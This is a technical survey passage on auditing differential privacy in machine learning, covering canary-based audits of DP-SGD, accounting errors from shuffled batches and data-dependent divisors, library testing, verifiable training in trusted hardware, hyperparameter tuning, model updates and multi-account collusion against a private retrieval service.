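Attacks on the final model alone used to fall far short of the proven limit, and nobody knew whether the attacks were weak or the models were more private than composition implied. In 2024, Annamalai and Emiliano De Cristofaro narrowed the gap by starting training from the worst parameters for privacy they could find. The DP-SGD guarantee has to hold for any starting parameters, so an auditor can choose ones that make a planted record, called a canary, easy to detect. Their canary was an ordinary input, and their attacker used only the final model. The results came close to the proven epsilon when every training step used every record.

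Cebere and colleagues inserted gradients instead, but their attacker had to choose the whole sequence before training and then saw only the final model. The attacker did best by putting the full clipped length into one parameter at every step, and then only had to check how far that parameter had moved. When the chosen gradient entered every step, this attack matched the limit from composition, so hiding the intermediate models gave no extra privacy.

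When the gradient entered only some of the steps, the same attack fell short of the limit, partly because this attacker can't influence the real records' gradients in the other steps. Cebere and colleagues therefore also let the attacker design the loss so that those gradients would respond to the earlier change. This attack again reached the limit when batches were large relative to the noise, but not when they were smaller. They read the shortfall with smaller batches as strong evidence that hiding the updates gives some protection even for non-convex losses, though less than for convex ones.

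Batch size matters in a similar way in Annamalai's construction. After a step that uses the target record, the evidence of its use persists only through the contributions of other records. Clipping limits the size of each contribution, so only a large batch can preserve the evidence despite the noise.

An attack on the final model is weaker when the other records are ordinary training data. Steinke and colleagues inserted chosen gradients into runs whose other records all had zero gradients, and the empirical epsilon came close to the heuristic. When the other records were real CIFAR-10 photos, the same attack gave a much lower empirical epsilon. Inserting images worked better than inserting gradients in that setting, because the auditor can measure the final model's error on an image without knowing anything about the earlier steps.

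| Audit | What the attacker sees | What the auditor plants | Proven epsilon | Empirical epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Every noisy update | 5,000 chosen gradients | 8 | 6.65 |
| Annamalai, artificial data | Final model | One record, with a worst-case loss | 10 | about 10 |
| Modi and colleagues, MNIST | Final model | A blank image | 10 | 3.7 |
| Steinke and colleagues, Gemma 2 | Final model | Text made of tokens missing from the other data | 8 | 2.1 |
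| Steinke and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Final model | A canary | 8 | 1.7 |

The audits use different statistics, so small differences between rows mean little. If the trade-off curve is roughly Gaussian, an empirical epsilon of 1.7 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.62. On CIFAR-10 at a proven epsilon of 8, the AUC is therefore 0.86 for chosen gradients when the attacker sees every step, about 0.62 for a canary when the attacker sees only the final model, and about 0.5 for ordinary photos.

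The first figure shows leakage that an attacker can achieve, so a better accountant can't remove it without further assumptions about the attacker or the loss. The other two could rise if someone finds a better attack. A developer who keeps the intermediate models secret probably gets more protection than one who publishes them, but for neural networks nobody can yet say how much more is guaranteed.

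### Filtering out the easiest targets

Modi and colleagues (August 2026) treat a low empirical epsilon as a goal in itself. Their method scores each training record, for example by the size of the largest entry in its gradient, and removes the highest-scoring records in each class after every pass through the data. Canaries tend to have unusual gradients, so the filter usually removes them early.

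The filter doesn't change the proven epsilon. Suppose two datasets differ by one extra record, and the filter removes the five highest-scoring records from each. If the extra record isn't among the five, the filter removes the same records from both datasets. If it is, the filter removes it and four others from the larger dataset, and removes the same four and one more from the smaller. In both cases the datasets still differ by one record, so the usual composition argument applies to the next step. This works only if a record's score depends only on that record and the current noisy model. If scores also depended on the average of the other records, one person's record could change the other records' scores and therefore which of them are removed.

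For each test, Modi and colleagues trained 200 models with a canary and 200 without, at a proven epsilon of 10. On MNIST, the filter lowered the empirical epsilon for a blank-image canary from 3.7 to 0. The table gives results for three other canaries.

| Canary | MNIST, no filter | MNIST, filter | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image altered to mislead the model | 3.03 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
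| Image with a wrong label | 2.45 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Image unlike the rest of the data | 3.46 | 0 | 2.93 | 0 |

Over 100 passes, the filter removed 8.3% of the MNIST training records and 10% of the CIFAR-10 training records. Test accuracy usually fell by less than 1.5 percentage points. The exception was a dataset of shopping records, where accuracy fell from 87.7% to 83.1% at an epsilon of 10.

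All the figures in the table rely on both statistical shortcuts, and the evidence is weaker without them. For the blank image, the unfiltered MNIST models had an empirical epsilon between 0.07 and 0.67 without the shortcuts, depending on how many models the auditors set aside to choose the threshold, while the filtered models had 0. On CIFAR-10 with the same kind of small network, the stricter method gave 0 both with and without the filter, so it couldn't detect any improvement.

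Modi and colleagues say the low figures could mean either that the filtered models are more private than the theory implies or that current audits are missing something. The first explanation is plausible for the canaries that the filter catches. In one experiment, the filter removed a canary after about 6 of the 100 passes. By the square-root law, this would reduce its μ to about a quarter of the original value. At a proven epsilon of 10, where μ is about 2, the highest possible AUC would fall from 0.92 to about 0.63, even for an attacker who sees every step.

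A record that stays in the data gets no such reduction, and the proven epsilon must cover the worst record that the filter could miss. Modi and colleagues found that the filter fails against an attacker who can insert gradients. With 500 chosen gradients just below the removal threshold, the filter didn't change the audit result. In another attack, two groups of gradients cancelled each other out until the filter removed one group and exposed the other, which raised the empirical epsilon from 4.4 to 27.3. That figure covers hundreds of canaries together, so it doesn't contradict the guarantee of 10 for a single record.

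The researchers couldn't reproduce the cancellation attack with planted inputs, because they couldn't control the size of the resulting gradients throughout training. They also designed an image to escape the filter, but the filter still removed it, on average, within the first 17 passes. These failures make the filter look more useful against realistic attackers, but they don't rule out a better canary, and most existing audits were designed for ordinary DP-SGD.

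The filter can also remove the data of people in small groups. Modi and colleagues tested this on a version of MNIST in which most digits in each class had one colour and a minority had another. When the minority made up 0.5% of a class, the filter removed all of it. When it made up 25%, the filter removed 3% to 4% of the minority and about 1% of the majority. The group that lost more of its data was also more exposed without the filter, with an empirical epsilon of 1.15 for a canary from the minority and 0.04 for one from the majority.

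## When the code that runs is not the code that was accounted for

An audit normally gives an empirical epsilon below the proven one. If the empirical epsilon is higher by more than statistical error can explain, the guarantee is false for the program that ran. Often the proof is correct but applies to a slightly different program, such as one that samples its batches differently.

### Shuffled batches

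Privacy accountants for DP-SGD usually assume that each record enters each batch independently at random. Most training programs instead shuffle the data, cut it into batches of equal size and work through them in order. This is faster because the program can read a large dataset in sequence and the hardware runs best with a fixed batch size. Abadi and colleagues also shuffled their data in 2016 and assumed independent sampling only "for ease of analysis". Modi and colleagues report that shuffling is still preferred in many large implementations.

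*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) shows why shuffled batches and independent sampling differ. Suppose every other record adds −1 to the sum of its batch. The target adds 1 if present, and if it is absent, a blank that adds 0 takes its place. With shuffled batches of 100, every sum is −100 except one, which is −98 with the target and −99 without it. A batch with a sum near −100 must be full of other records, so the attacker can rule it out and focus on the batch that stands out. Under independent sampling, the attacker learns nothing from the other records in a batch about whether the target is there too.

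With a noise multiplier of 0.5 and a delta of one in a million, one pass of 10,000 steps has an epsilon below 1.96 with independent sampling and above 10.99 with shuffling. Leaving the records in a fixed order gives about 11.00, so shuffling adds almost no protection over a fixed order here. With a noise multiplier of 1.3, epsilon is below 0.031 with independent sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling.

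The epsilon of 11 comes from very rare outputs, in which the noise pushes the target's batch about 4.5 standard deviations further in the record's direction. This happens in roughly three runs in a million. A push that large identifies the batch, whatever order the batches are in. An AUC measurement would never detect such outputs, so it could not reveal the error.

A second paper, *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), extended the result to several passes through the data. It also introduced a method that uses massively parallel computation to do independent sampling on very large datasets. This weakens the practical case for shuffling.

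Drawing a new random batch of the same size at every step causes a similar problem. When the target enters the batch, it replaces another record. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the sum can change by twice the clipping limit, so the program needs twice as much noise. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 10,000 steps, a sampling rate of 0.001 and a noise multiplier of 0.8. At a delta of one in a million, epsilon is 0.96 with independent sampling and 15.26 with fixed-size batches. At a delta of one in ten thousand, the values are 0.64 and 10.62.

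### An audit of shuffled training

*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) tested 101 combinations of settings from two well-known papers on private training, one on image classifiers and one on language models. The image paper reports shuffling the data but using the formula for independent sampling. The language paper doesn't mention shuffling, but its code uses a standard data loader that shuffles.

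The audit simulated the noisy sums for each setting ten million times and scored them by their likelihood ratio. In about two-thirds of the settings, the empirical epsilon was substantially higher than the stated one. The table gives the largest gap for each dataset.

| Dataset | Noise multiplier | Stated epsilon | Empirical epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places-365 (images) | 1.00 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
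| CIFAR-10 (images) | 3.00 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| SST-2 (text) | 0.79 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI (text) | 0.87 | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| MNLI (text) | 0.73 | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Persona-Chat (text) | 0.82 | 2.99 | 11.08 |

The attacker in these tests dictates the gradient of every record, which would make a real model useless. The team also trained small models on 10,000 real records and let the attacker insert only the target's gradient and one gradient in each of the other batches. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with a stated epsilon of 1, the result was 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000. The second result doesn't contradict the guarantee. When the attacker could insert only the target's gradient, the result never exceeded the stated epsilon. The published guarantees are wrong, but nobody has shown that an ordinary outsider could exploit the difference.

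Some programs don't even shuffle properly. They shuffle only within a small buffer, or form the batches first and then shuffle the order of the batches, which keeps neighbouring records in the file together. At a stated epsilon of 0.1, the empirical epsilon was 0.09 with full shuffling, 0.29 with a buffer of 1,000 records out of 10,000, and 1.00 when the batches were formed first. Annamalai and colleagues searched public code on GitHub and found 290 files that batch before shuffling, against about 10,800 with the correct order. That code was for ordinary training, where the order has no privacy consequences, but developers often build private training on top of such code.

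### Dividing by the batch size

DP-SGD divides the noisy sum of gradients by the expected batch size, which is N × q for N records. The usual privacy proof covers the sum before this division. If the program calculates the divisor from the data, adding the target record raises it from N × q to (N + 1) × q. Wang, Cui and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) that the larger divisor also shrinks the noise, and that an attacker can measure the noise level.

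Every parameter gets its own noise draw, so a model with n parameters gives the attacker n draws from which to estimate the standard deviation. The relative error of that estimate is about 1/√(2n), while the target changes the standard deviation by a share of about 1/N. If the attacker can separate the noise from the gradients, the noise level alone gives

μ ≈ √(2n)/N

per step. For a model with 1.49 million parameters and 60,000 training records, this is about 0.03, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.51. Over 1,000 steps, μ grows to 0.91 and the AUC to 0.74. A larger noise multiplier doesn't help, because it raises both noise levels by the same factor.

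Wang and colleagues audited single steps of four published training methods, using datasets of four and five images. All four methods leaked more than their stated guarantees allow. This is unsurprising with so few records, because the fifth image changes the noise level by 20%, and an attacker can measure that level to within half a percent even with the smaller models, which have about 26,000 parameters. The audit needed too much computation to run on large datasets. For 60,000 images, the team instead calculated that its analysis supports a noticeably weaker guarantee than the stated one for the three methods that divide by the expected batch size. The analysis proves an actual violation only for steps that use every record, and it doesn't measure one over a full training run.

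The default divisor in Opacus, Meta's library for private training, depends on the version. Versions 0.12 and 0.13 divide by the actual number of records in the batch, versions 0.14 and 0.15 by the expected number, and versions 1.0 to 1.5.4 by the expected number rounded down. Rounding usually makes the divisor the same with and without the target. At a sampling rate of 0.005, one extra record changes it for only one dataset size in 200. When it does change, it changes by a whole unit, for example from 700 with 140,199 records to 701 with 140,200. In that case, for the model with 1.49 million parameters, the formula with 700 in place of N gives a μ of about 2.5 for a single step.

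Dividing by a fixed public constant removes the problem. If the developer chooses the constant without looking at the data, the division is a calculation on an output that is already private. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues note that such a constant can be treated as part of the learning rate, and under Wang and colleagues' theorem the original guarantee holds whenever the two divisors are equal. The sampling rate must also be fixed without looking at the data, because the target can affect it if the program calculates it as the batch size divided by N.

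This answer works only if the code uses a constant. Lebeda and colleagues follow earlier work in treating the expected batch size as public, but a developer can't safely publish the exact number of records under a guarantee that covers adding or removing one record. An attacker who knows all the other records could compare their count with the published number and learn whether the remaining record was included. The flaw is therefore in programs that recalculate the divisor from the data, not in DP-SGD itself, and fixing it doesn't reduce accuracy.

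### Replacing a record

An accountant can also model the code correctly but calculate epsilon for a different guarantee from the one a reader has in mind. Most DP-SGD accountants calculate epsilon for adding or removing a record. Suppose an attacker already knows that a patient is in the data and wants to know whether the patient's test was positive. Both candidate datasets contain the patient and differ only in the test result, so the relevant guarantee is the one for replacing a record.

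As with fixed-size batches, the two versions of the record can push the gradient sum in opposite directions, which doubles μ if every record enters every step. When μ doubles from 1 to 2, epsilon at a delta of 0.00001 rises from 4.38 to about 10, and the highest possible AUC for telling the two versions apart rises from 0.76 to 0.92.

*Beyond Membership* (2025) tested this with canaries designed for replacement. The measured leakage exceeded the guarantee for adding or removing a record but closely followed the guarantee for replacement. The paper concludes that the usual accounting overstates protection against attackers who infer an attribute or a label. The usual guarantee is still the right one for membership inference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) lists "unbounded" as another name for the add-or-remove convention and "bounded" as another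 name for the replacement convention.

Even adding and removing a record need separate calculations. Lebeda and colleagues consider a mechanism with a sampling rate of one half that reports whether a record is in its batch and is right three times out of four. After one run, comparing the outputs with the record against those without it gives the largest delta at every epsilon. After two runs, the reverse comparison gives a larger delta at some epsilons. At an epsilon of 0.29, an accountant that checked only the first direction would report a delta of 0.17, when the true value is 0.23. Google's privacy library avoids this error by calculating both directions and taking the larger result. Lebeda and colleagues found no such reversal for Gaussian noise, but they haven't proved that none exists.

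Tight accounting is still an open problem for replacement with fixed-size batches. Koskela and colleagues' 2019 paper on numerical accounting wrongly treated this case as identical to independent sampling.

### Testing privacy libraries

A conventional audit can reveal that a guarantee is false, but it doesn't show which line of code is at fault. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere and colleagues describe a test that looks inside the program:

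1. Run the program on one dataset and record the output of every noisy operation.
2. Run it on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers, but make each noisy operation return the output recorded in the first run.
3. Compare all the intermediate values that should depend only on those outputs. If any differ, data has bypassed the noise.
4. At each noisy operation, compare the inputs from the two runs. If they are further apart than the program assumes, it adds too little noise.

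A divisor calculated from the number of records would fail the third step, because it would differ even though the noisy sums were identical. A second version of the test samples each noisy operation separately, to catch operations that add the wrong noise. This takes far less computation than auditing the whole program.

The team tested 12 open-source libraries, including Opacus, IBM's Diffprivlib and SmartNoise SDK, and found 13 privacy violations. The violations ranged from errors in calculating how much one record could change a result during data preparation to program logic that depended directly on the data. Wang and colleagues add that an earlier test of Opacus's rounded divisor on small datasets gave an empirical epsilon of about 2.5, while the library's accountant computed 1.2.

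Passing the test doesn't prove that a program is private, since another pair of datasets might expose a bug. Checking the size of each record's effect also wouldn't reveal that batches were formed by shuffling, because each step still clips the gradients and adds noise correctly. Someone still has to check that the program forms its batches the way the privacy accounting assumes. Libraries such as OpenDP prevent many errors by letting developers combine only approved operations, but adopting one can mean rewriting much of an existing system.

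### Letting outsiders check which code ran

All these tests assume that the company runs the code it shows to auditors. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets outsiders check this. Google Research announced the system in October 2026, and Google already uses it to train models for Gboard, its Android keyboard.

The system relies on trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that hide data from the machine's operator and can prove which software they are running. Google publishes the training program in a public log, so anyone can read it and check how it clips and adds noise. Before uploading data, a phone checks that the program is in the log, then encrypts the data and ties it to that program. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, gives the decryption key only to the approved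 software.

The system also restricts where a program can resume after a crash. Suppose a program trains for 1,000 rounds, publishes a model every ten rounds and fails in round 206. It can resume only from a state saved after one of rounds 200 to 205. If it resumed from an earlier state, it would publish the model for round 200 again with new noise, and an attacker could average the two versions to remove some of the noise.

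In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, an English model from the new system performed about as well as the previous production model on typing speed and corrections.

| | Previous model | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-concentrated privacy budget | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Mu | 1.13 | 0.66 |
| Highest AUC | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

The values of μ and AUC follow from the budgets because this kind of training with correlated noise is a single Gaussian mechanism. The better guarantee comes from scheduling, not from the verification. The old system had to use whichever phones were available, while the new one collects the data first and can spread out each phone's contributions. In another English run of 5,000 rounds, this cut the maximum number of uses per phone from eight to three and raised the minimum gap between uses from 561 rounds to 1,822.

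The guarantee now depends on the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted execution environments have known security weaknesses. The operator can also see which encrypted uploads each round uses, so the accounting can't include the privacy gain from random sampling. So far the system has trained models of up to 10 million parameters. Larger models may need GPUs, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) addresses verifiable private training on older GPUs.

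Proving that a published program ran does not prove that the program is private. The paper's short demonstration program, meant only to show how the interface works, adds a random whole number between −10 and 10 to a total. If one person's data raised the total by 1, one time in 21 the output would be a number that could not occur without that person. The protected hardware would run this program exactly as published, and an outsider would have to read the code to notice the problem.

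## Tuning runs, model updates and people with several records

If the epsilon for a DP-SGD training run is correct, it limits what that run reveals about one record. But the developer probably trained trial models first, may release an updated model later, and may hold several records from the same person. Each of these can give an attacker evidence that the run's epsilon doesn't cover.

### Trial runs

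Developers usually choose the learning rate, batch size and other settings by training many models and keeping the best. The chosen settings can reveal who was in the data, even if they are only a few numbers. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, show this with a small classifier trained without noise on 40 points. One setting controls how heavily training penalises errors, and raising it made the classifier less accurate. After they added eight identical outliers to one class, accuracy peaked when the setting was around 8. Someone who sees a published setting of 8 can therefore guess that the outliers were in the data. Training the final model with DP-SGD wouldn't prevent this, because the guess relies only on the published setting.

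Tuning without noise and then training once with noise is still common. *DC-SGD* (2025), which proposes a way to set the clipping limit during training, notes that most existing work ignores the privacy loss from tuning.

If every trial run is private, composition gives a valid total epsilon for all of them. Publishing only the best model and deleting the rest does not reduce this total in the worst case. *Private Selection from Private Candidates* (Liu and Talwar, 2018) shows that the best of m runs, each with an epsilon of ε, can have an epsilon of mε.

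Suppose each run has an epsilon of 0.1 and produces either a good model or a poor one. A run is poor with probability 52.5% if the target record is in the data and 47.5% if it isn't. The developer trains ten models and publishes the best, so the published model is poor only if all ten are. This happens with probability 0.16% with the record and 0.06% without it. The ratio is e, so the epsilon of the whole search is 1.

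This increase comes entirely from a rare outcome. An attacker who sees only whether the published model is good or poor has an AUC of 0.5005, compared with 0.525 for a single run. In this example, searching weakens the average attack even though it multiplies epsilon by ten.

### Stopping at random

The developer can avoid the factor of m by leaving the number of runs to chance. In Liu and Talwar's method, the program picks settings at random, trains a model, and stops with a fixed probability γ. Otherwise it repeats these steps. When it stops, it publishes the best model it has trained. If each run has an epsilon of ε and a delta of zero, the whole search has an epsilon of at most 3ε, however many runs it takes.

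To see where the 3 comes from, let q(y) be the probability that a run produces model y, and B(y) the probability that it produces a better one. The search publishes y if one run produces it and no run beats it. Ignoring ties, the sum over all possible numbers of runs is

Pr[publish y] = γ · q(y) / (γ + (1 − γ) · B(y))².

The target record can change q(y) by a factor of at most e^ε. It can change B(y) by at most the same factor, which changes the squared denominator by a factor of at most e^(2ε). The probability of publishing y therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(3ε).

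Papernot and Steinke instead draw the number of runs from the logarithmic distribution. The denominator is then no longer squared, and the total falls to 2ε. However, the number of runs becomes less predictable. If both methods average ten runs, Liu and Talwar's stops after a single run 10% of the time, and the logarithmic version 27% of the time. Very long searches are also more likely with the logarithmic version.

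A developer who knows in advance how good the model must be can also get a 2ε privacy guarantee by stopping at the first model that reaches the target. If at least one of K candidate settings reaches it in half of its runs, Liu and Talwar's algorithm needs at most 2K runs on average.

DP-SGD has a nonzero delta, so Papernot and Steinke also prove a version for Rényi accounting. Suppose each run is equivalent to a Gaussian mechanism with a μ of 0.45. At a delta of one in a million, the basic Rényi conversion gives an epsilon of about 2.5 for one run. If the number of runs is drawn from the logarithmic distribution with a mean of ten, the epsilon for the whole search is about 3.7, compared with 8.4 for ten runs under composition.

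Comparing the models also requires data. Scoring them on the training records uses more of the privacy budget. Separate records avoid this, but the scores must still be computed in a way that protects the people in those records.

Koskela and Kulkarni (2023) point out in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling* that random stopping still gives a considerably higher epsilon than a single run, and that every candidate needs its own training run. They tune on a random subset of the data and extrapolate the best settings to the full dataset, which reduces both epsilon and the computation needed. Choosing the clipping limit automatically also helps, because it leaves fewer settings to tune. Bao and Bindschaedler describe DP-HyPO, a private method that, unlike random search, uses the results of earlier runs to decide which settings to try next.

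### Updates to a model

Many companies retrain their models as new data arrive, and an attacker can compare the versions. Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, explain the danger with simple averages. Suppose a publisher releases exact averages A₀ over the first n − t people, then t more people join and it releases A₁ over all n. Anyone who knows n and t can calculate

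(n · A₁ − (n − t) · A₀) / t,

which is the average over the newcomers alone.

Suppose 30 people join a dataset of a million, and each person has 4,000 yes-or-no attributes. The attack that checks how closely a person resembles the averages has an AUC of about 0.52 if it uses only the second set. After the subtraction, the attacker has 4,000 exact averages over 30 people, which were enough to identify most of the members in the earlier OpenDP example.

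If the publisher protects each release with differential privacy, the newcomers' guarantee covers this attack. They appear only in the second release, and its epsilon holds even against an attacker who knows every other record. The first release only helps a real attacker get closer to that worst case. The million people in the original data appear in both releases, so their privacy losses add up.

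The same idea works on trained models. Jagielski and colleagues run an ordinary membership attack on the old model and on the new one, then take the difference or ratio of the two scores. If the new model is much more confident about a record than the old one, the record was probably in the update. On Fashion-MNIST, comparing scores this way raised the share of correct guesses from 52% to 79%. The attacker needs the scores because combining only the two yes-or-no answers gives no extra power.

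Updates leaked more when the new data differed more from the old. For small updates, retraining on all the data leaked less than training on the new records alone, but for large updates it leaked more. Differential privacy gave strong protection at small epsilons but only modest protection at large ones. In some settings, Jagielski and colleagues measured leakage within a factor of 2.0 to 3.6 of the proven limit.

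### Where the evidence is in a sequence of releases

*Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) shows that an attacker doesn't always learn more about a record from a new version. In the paper's setting, a publisher collects data in equal batches and, after each batch, releases the exact mean of all the data so far. The target record is in at most one batch, and the attacker knows which batch that would be.

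An attacker can use the subtraction above to recover the mean of the record's batch from the means released just before and just after that batch was added. The best attack uses only this batch mean, because earlier releases don't include the record and each later release only combines the previous mean with a batch that doesn't contain the record. The attack is therefore equally strong after ten releases and after a thousand.

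An attacker who sees only the latest mean does worse as batches are added, because the target's record is averaged with more data. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution, each batch has ten records, and the target lies five standard deviations from the population mean. An attacker who sees the means just before and after the target's batch is added achieves an AUC of about 0.87. With only the final mean, the AUC is about 0.64 after ten batches and 0.54 after 100.

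Attackers may already know the date, for instance because they know when someone subscribed to a service. If they don't, they can check every update and combine the results. In Michel and colleagues' simulations, this combined attack became less reliable as the number of releases grew but still did better than an attack on the final mean.

The result depends on the means being exact. If the publisher adds new noise to the running total at every release, the attacker can't recover the batch exactly, but every later total gives them another noisy measurement of the record. With the same amount of noise each time, μ grows with the square root of the number of releases since the record arrived. The publisher can prevent this growth by adding noise once to each batch's total and calculating all later means from the noisy totals.

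For models trained by gradient descent, the evidence about a record's membership is concentrated in one update only if training uses the record in that update alone, the update depends only on the previous released model, and the attacker has that model. The evidence is no longer confined to one update if later training phases use the record again, or if the training program carries over information from past gradients.

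Michel and colleagues tested an attack based on this idea on a simple Fashion-MNIST classifier trained with DP-SGD at an epsilon of 8. They trained it in up to ten phases, each on a separate part of the data, and released a model after each phase. The attack used the change in parameters during the phase that might contain the canary. Of the attacks they tested, only this one had an empirical epsilon that stayed above zero as the number of releases grew. Canaries that entered in later phases were easier to detect, possibly because ordinary gradients are smaller by then.

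### Several models from the same data

A developer may also train several models on the same records, for example a small one for phones and a large one for servers. An attacker who has both models is in the same position as one who has seen two training steps. If each model has a μ of 1, the pair has a μ of 1.41, and the highest AUC rises from 0.76 to 0.84. With ten such models, it would be 0.987.

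Combining models that already have a joint guarantee doesn't weaken that guarantee, because the calculation doesn't use the data again. If only the combined model becomes public, its guarantee may be stronger than the joint one. In *Differentially Private Model Merging*, Yin, Zaheer and Li (2026) study two ways of combining models: publishing one chosen at random, and publishing a weighted average of their parameters.

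Suppose a publisher calculates the same statistic twice, with independent noise and a μ of 1 each time. Publishing one version at random has a μ of 1. Publishing their average has a μ of 1.41, the same as publishing both, because averaging reduces the noise by a factor of √2, which also makes the average more accurate. Yin and colleagues prove that for noisy means, when one record has a small enough effect, a suitable weighted average is at least as accurate as random selection within the same Rényi budget. This result doesn't automatically extend to neural networks.

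The privacy guarantee weakens if the publisher also uses the exact, non-private value. Averaging that value with one of these noisy statistics halves the noise and raises μ to 2. If the publisher instead releases the exact value with probability 1%, the guarantee may hold only with a delta of about 0.01, which is far too large for most datasets.

The developer must also know how the models being merged were trained. Yin and colleagues consider a merging method that uses only two finished models and their stated guarantees, and must produce a model with an epsilon between the two. For the merged model to meet that epsilon however the inputs were trained, it must depend almost entirely on the more private one. Merging therefore can't make up for missing privacy accounting in an input model.

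### Several accounts

Companies sometimes set a privacy budget for each customer account. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) examines such budgets for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a service looks up documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model. The service adds Gaussian noise to each document's relevance score before choosing which documents to retrieve. The noise keeps each account within its own epsilon, but people who control several accounts can pool what they see.

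If k accounts query the same collection with independent noise, the signal grows by a factor of √k, just as it does over k training steps. Burnat calculates that an epsilon of 1 per account becomes about 3.2 for ten accounts and 7.1 for 50. These figures leave out the second term of the advanced composition rule; with it, Burnat's upper bound is about 3.9 for ten accounts and 10.7 for 50.

The main experiment gives the attacker the noisy score itself. Each account asks the same question 10,000 times, and the attacker averages all the answers. The predicted AUC is

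Φ( √k · ε / (2√2 · √(ln(1/δ) · ln(1.25n/δ))) ),

where n is the number of questions per account, and ε and δ are the guarantee for one account. The table compares the prediction with the measured AUC for an epsilon of 4 and a delta of one in a million.

| Accounts | Predicted AUC | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 0.544 | 0.539 |
| 5 | 0.570 | 0.563 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.596 |
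| 20 | 0.638 | 0.638 |

The measurements closely follow the square-root law, in one of the few direct tests of composition. The AUCs are low for an epsilon of 4 because the service sets its noise with the advanced composition rule and a loose formula for Gaussian noise. One account has a μ of only about 0.11, which corresponds to an epsilon of 0.45. The twenty accounts together have an epsilon of about 2.3, still less than the 4 promised for each. If the service had used a tight accountant and added only as much noise as an epsilon of 4 requires, one account could reach an AUC of 0.72 and twenty could exceed 0.99.

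Users see which documents the service retrieves but not their scores. In a test with a million passages and an epsilon of 16 per account, an attacker who saw only the top five results had an AUC of 0.500 with one account and 0.539 with twenty. With access to the internal scores, the attacker's AUC would have risen from 0.508 to 0.582. On a collection of about 50 documents, however, the top five results alone gave an AUC of 0.598 with one account and 0.814 with twenty.

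To limit the leakage to a group of accounts, the provider has to divide the budget by about the square root of the largest group it expects. Burnat proposes detecting such groups by looking for accounts that ask similar questions. This caught every group in the tests, but attackers who deliberately vary their questions can avoid detection.

### Budgets that renew

Apple's early system, described at the start, renewed each user's epsilon allowance daily. The 2017 study that reconstructed these budgets treated the daily losses as additive. Apple objected that it didn't link a user's different kinds of data or build profiles over time. That practice may well have reduced the real risk, but the mathematical guarantee has to cover someone who receives all the reports and links them.

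A daily limit on epsilon gives little long-term protection to facts that don't change. Suppose a phone answers the same yes-or-no question once a day, with new randomness and an epsilon of 1. Each answer is true 73% of the time. After 30 days, someone who picks the most frequent answer is right 99.6% of the time. Facts that change every day are safer, because each day's report concerns something new.

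### Privacy filters and odometers

Enforcing a lifetime limit requires a program that tracks how much of it has been used. This is difficult because analysts decide what to do next after seeing earlier results. Standard composition rules allow them to choose each mechanism this way, but require the number of mechanisms and the epsilon of each to be fixed in advance. In practice, a team might see a disappointing model and decide to use a larger epsilon for the next one.

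A privacy filter enforces a limit on total privacy loss that the organisation sets beforehand. Before each analysis, it adds that analysis's privacy loss to the total so far, and blocks the analysis if the sum exceeds the limit. For Gaussian mechanisms, the filter can add up the squares of μ. Suppose the limit is a μ of 1 and the team has run analyses with a μ of 0.5 and 0.6. Their squares add up to 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61, which leaves 0.39. The filter would allow another analysis with a μ of 0.6, which adds 0.36, but block one with a μ of 0.7, which adds 0.49.

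A privacy odometer reports an upper bound on the privacy loss so far, and the team decides when to stop without a fixed limit. The bound has to hold at all steps simultaneously, because the team may stop precisely when the outputs look unusual. If each reading could be too low with probability 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 readings is too low could be far higher. An odometer therefore needs a somewhat larger bound than a calculation for a number of steps fixed in advance.

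Some methods let the privacy guarantee depend on the result. A developer might train with a small epsilon, check privately whether the model is accurate enough, and increase epsilon only if it isn't. Because the final epsilon is known only afterwards, this is called an ex-post guarantee. *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (2025) extends private tuning to this case.

A filter protects people only if every use of their data goes through it. If two teams hold copies of the same data and each has a filter with a limit of μ = 1, the combined μ can reach 1.41. The per-account budgets in the retrieval service had the same weakness.

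### Several records from one person

All the guarantees so far protect one record. If a person contributes k records, an attacker who wants to know whether that person is in the data must tell apart two datasets that differ in k records. Applying the definition k times, once for each record, gives what is known as group privacy:

ε_person = k · ε and δ_person = δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

With ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001, someone with five records has an epsilon of 10 and a delta of about 0.03.

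For Gaussian noise, μ can also grow k-fold, because all k records can shift the same sum in the same direction while the program draws the noise only once. Over k separate releases, each with its own noise, μ grows only by a factor of √k. The table compares the two cases for a starting μ of 0.2.

| k | Mu, one record in k releases | Highest AUC | Mu, k records in one release | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
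| 1 | 0.20 | 0.556 | 0.20 | 0.556 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.611 | 0.80 | 0.714 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.673 | 2.00 | 0.921 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.760 | 5.00 | 0.9998 |

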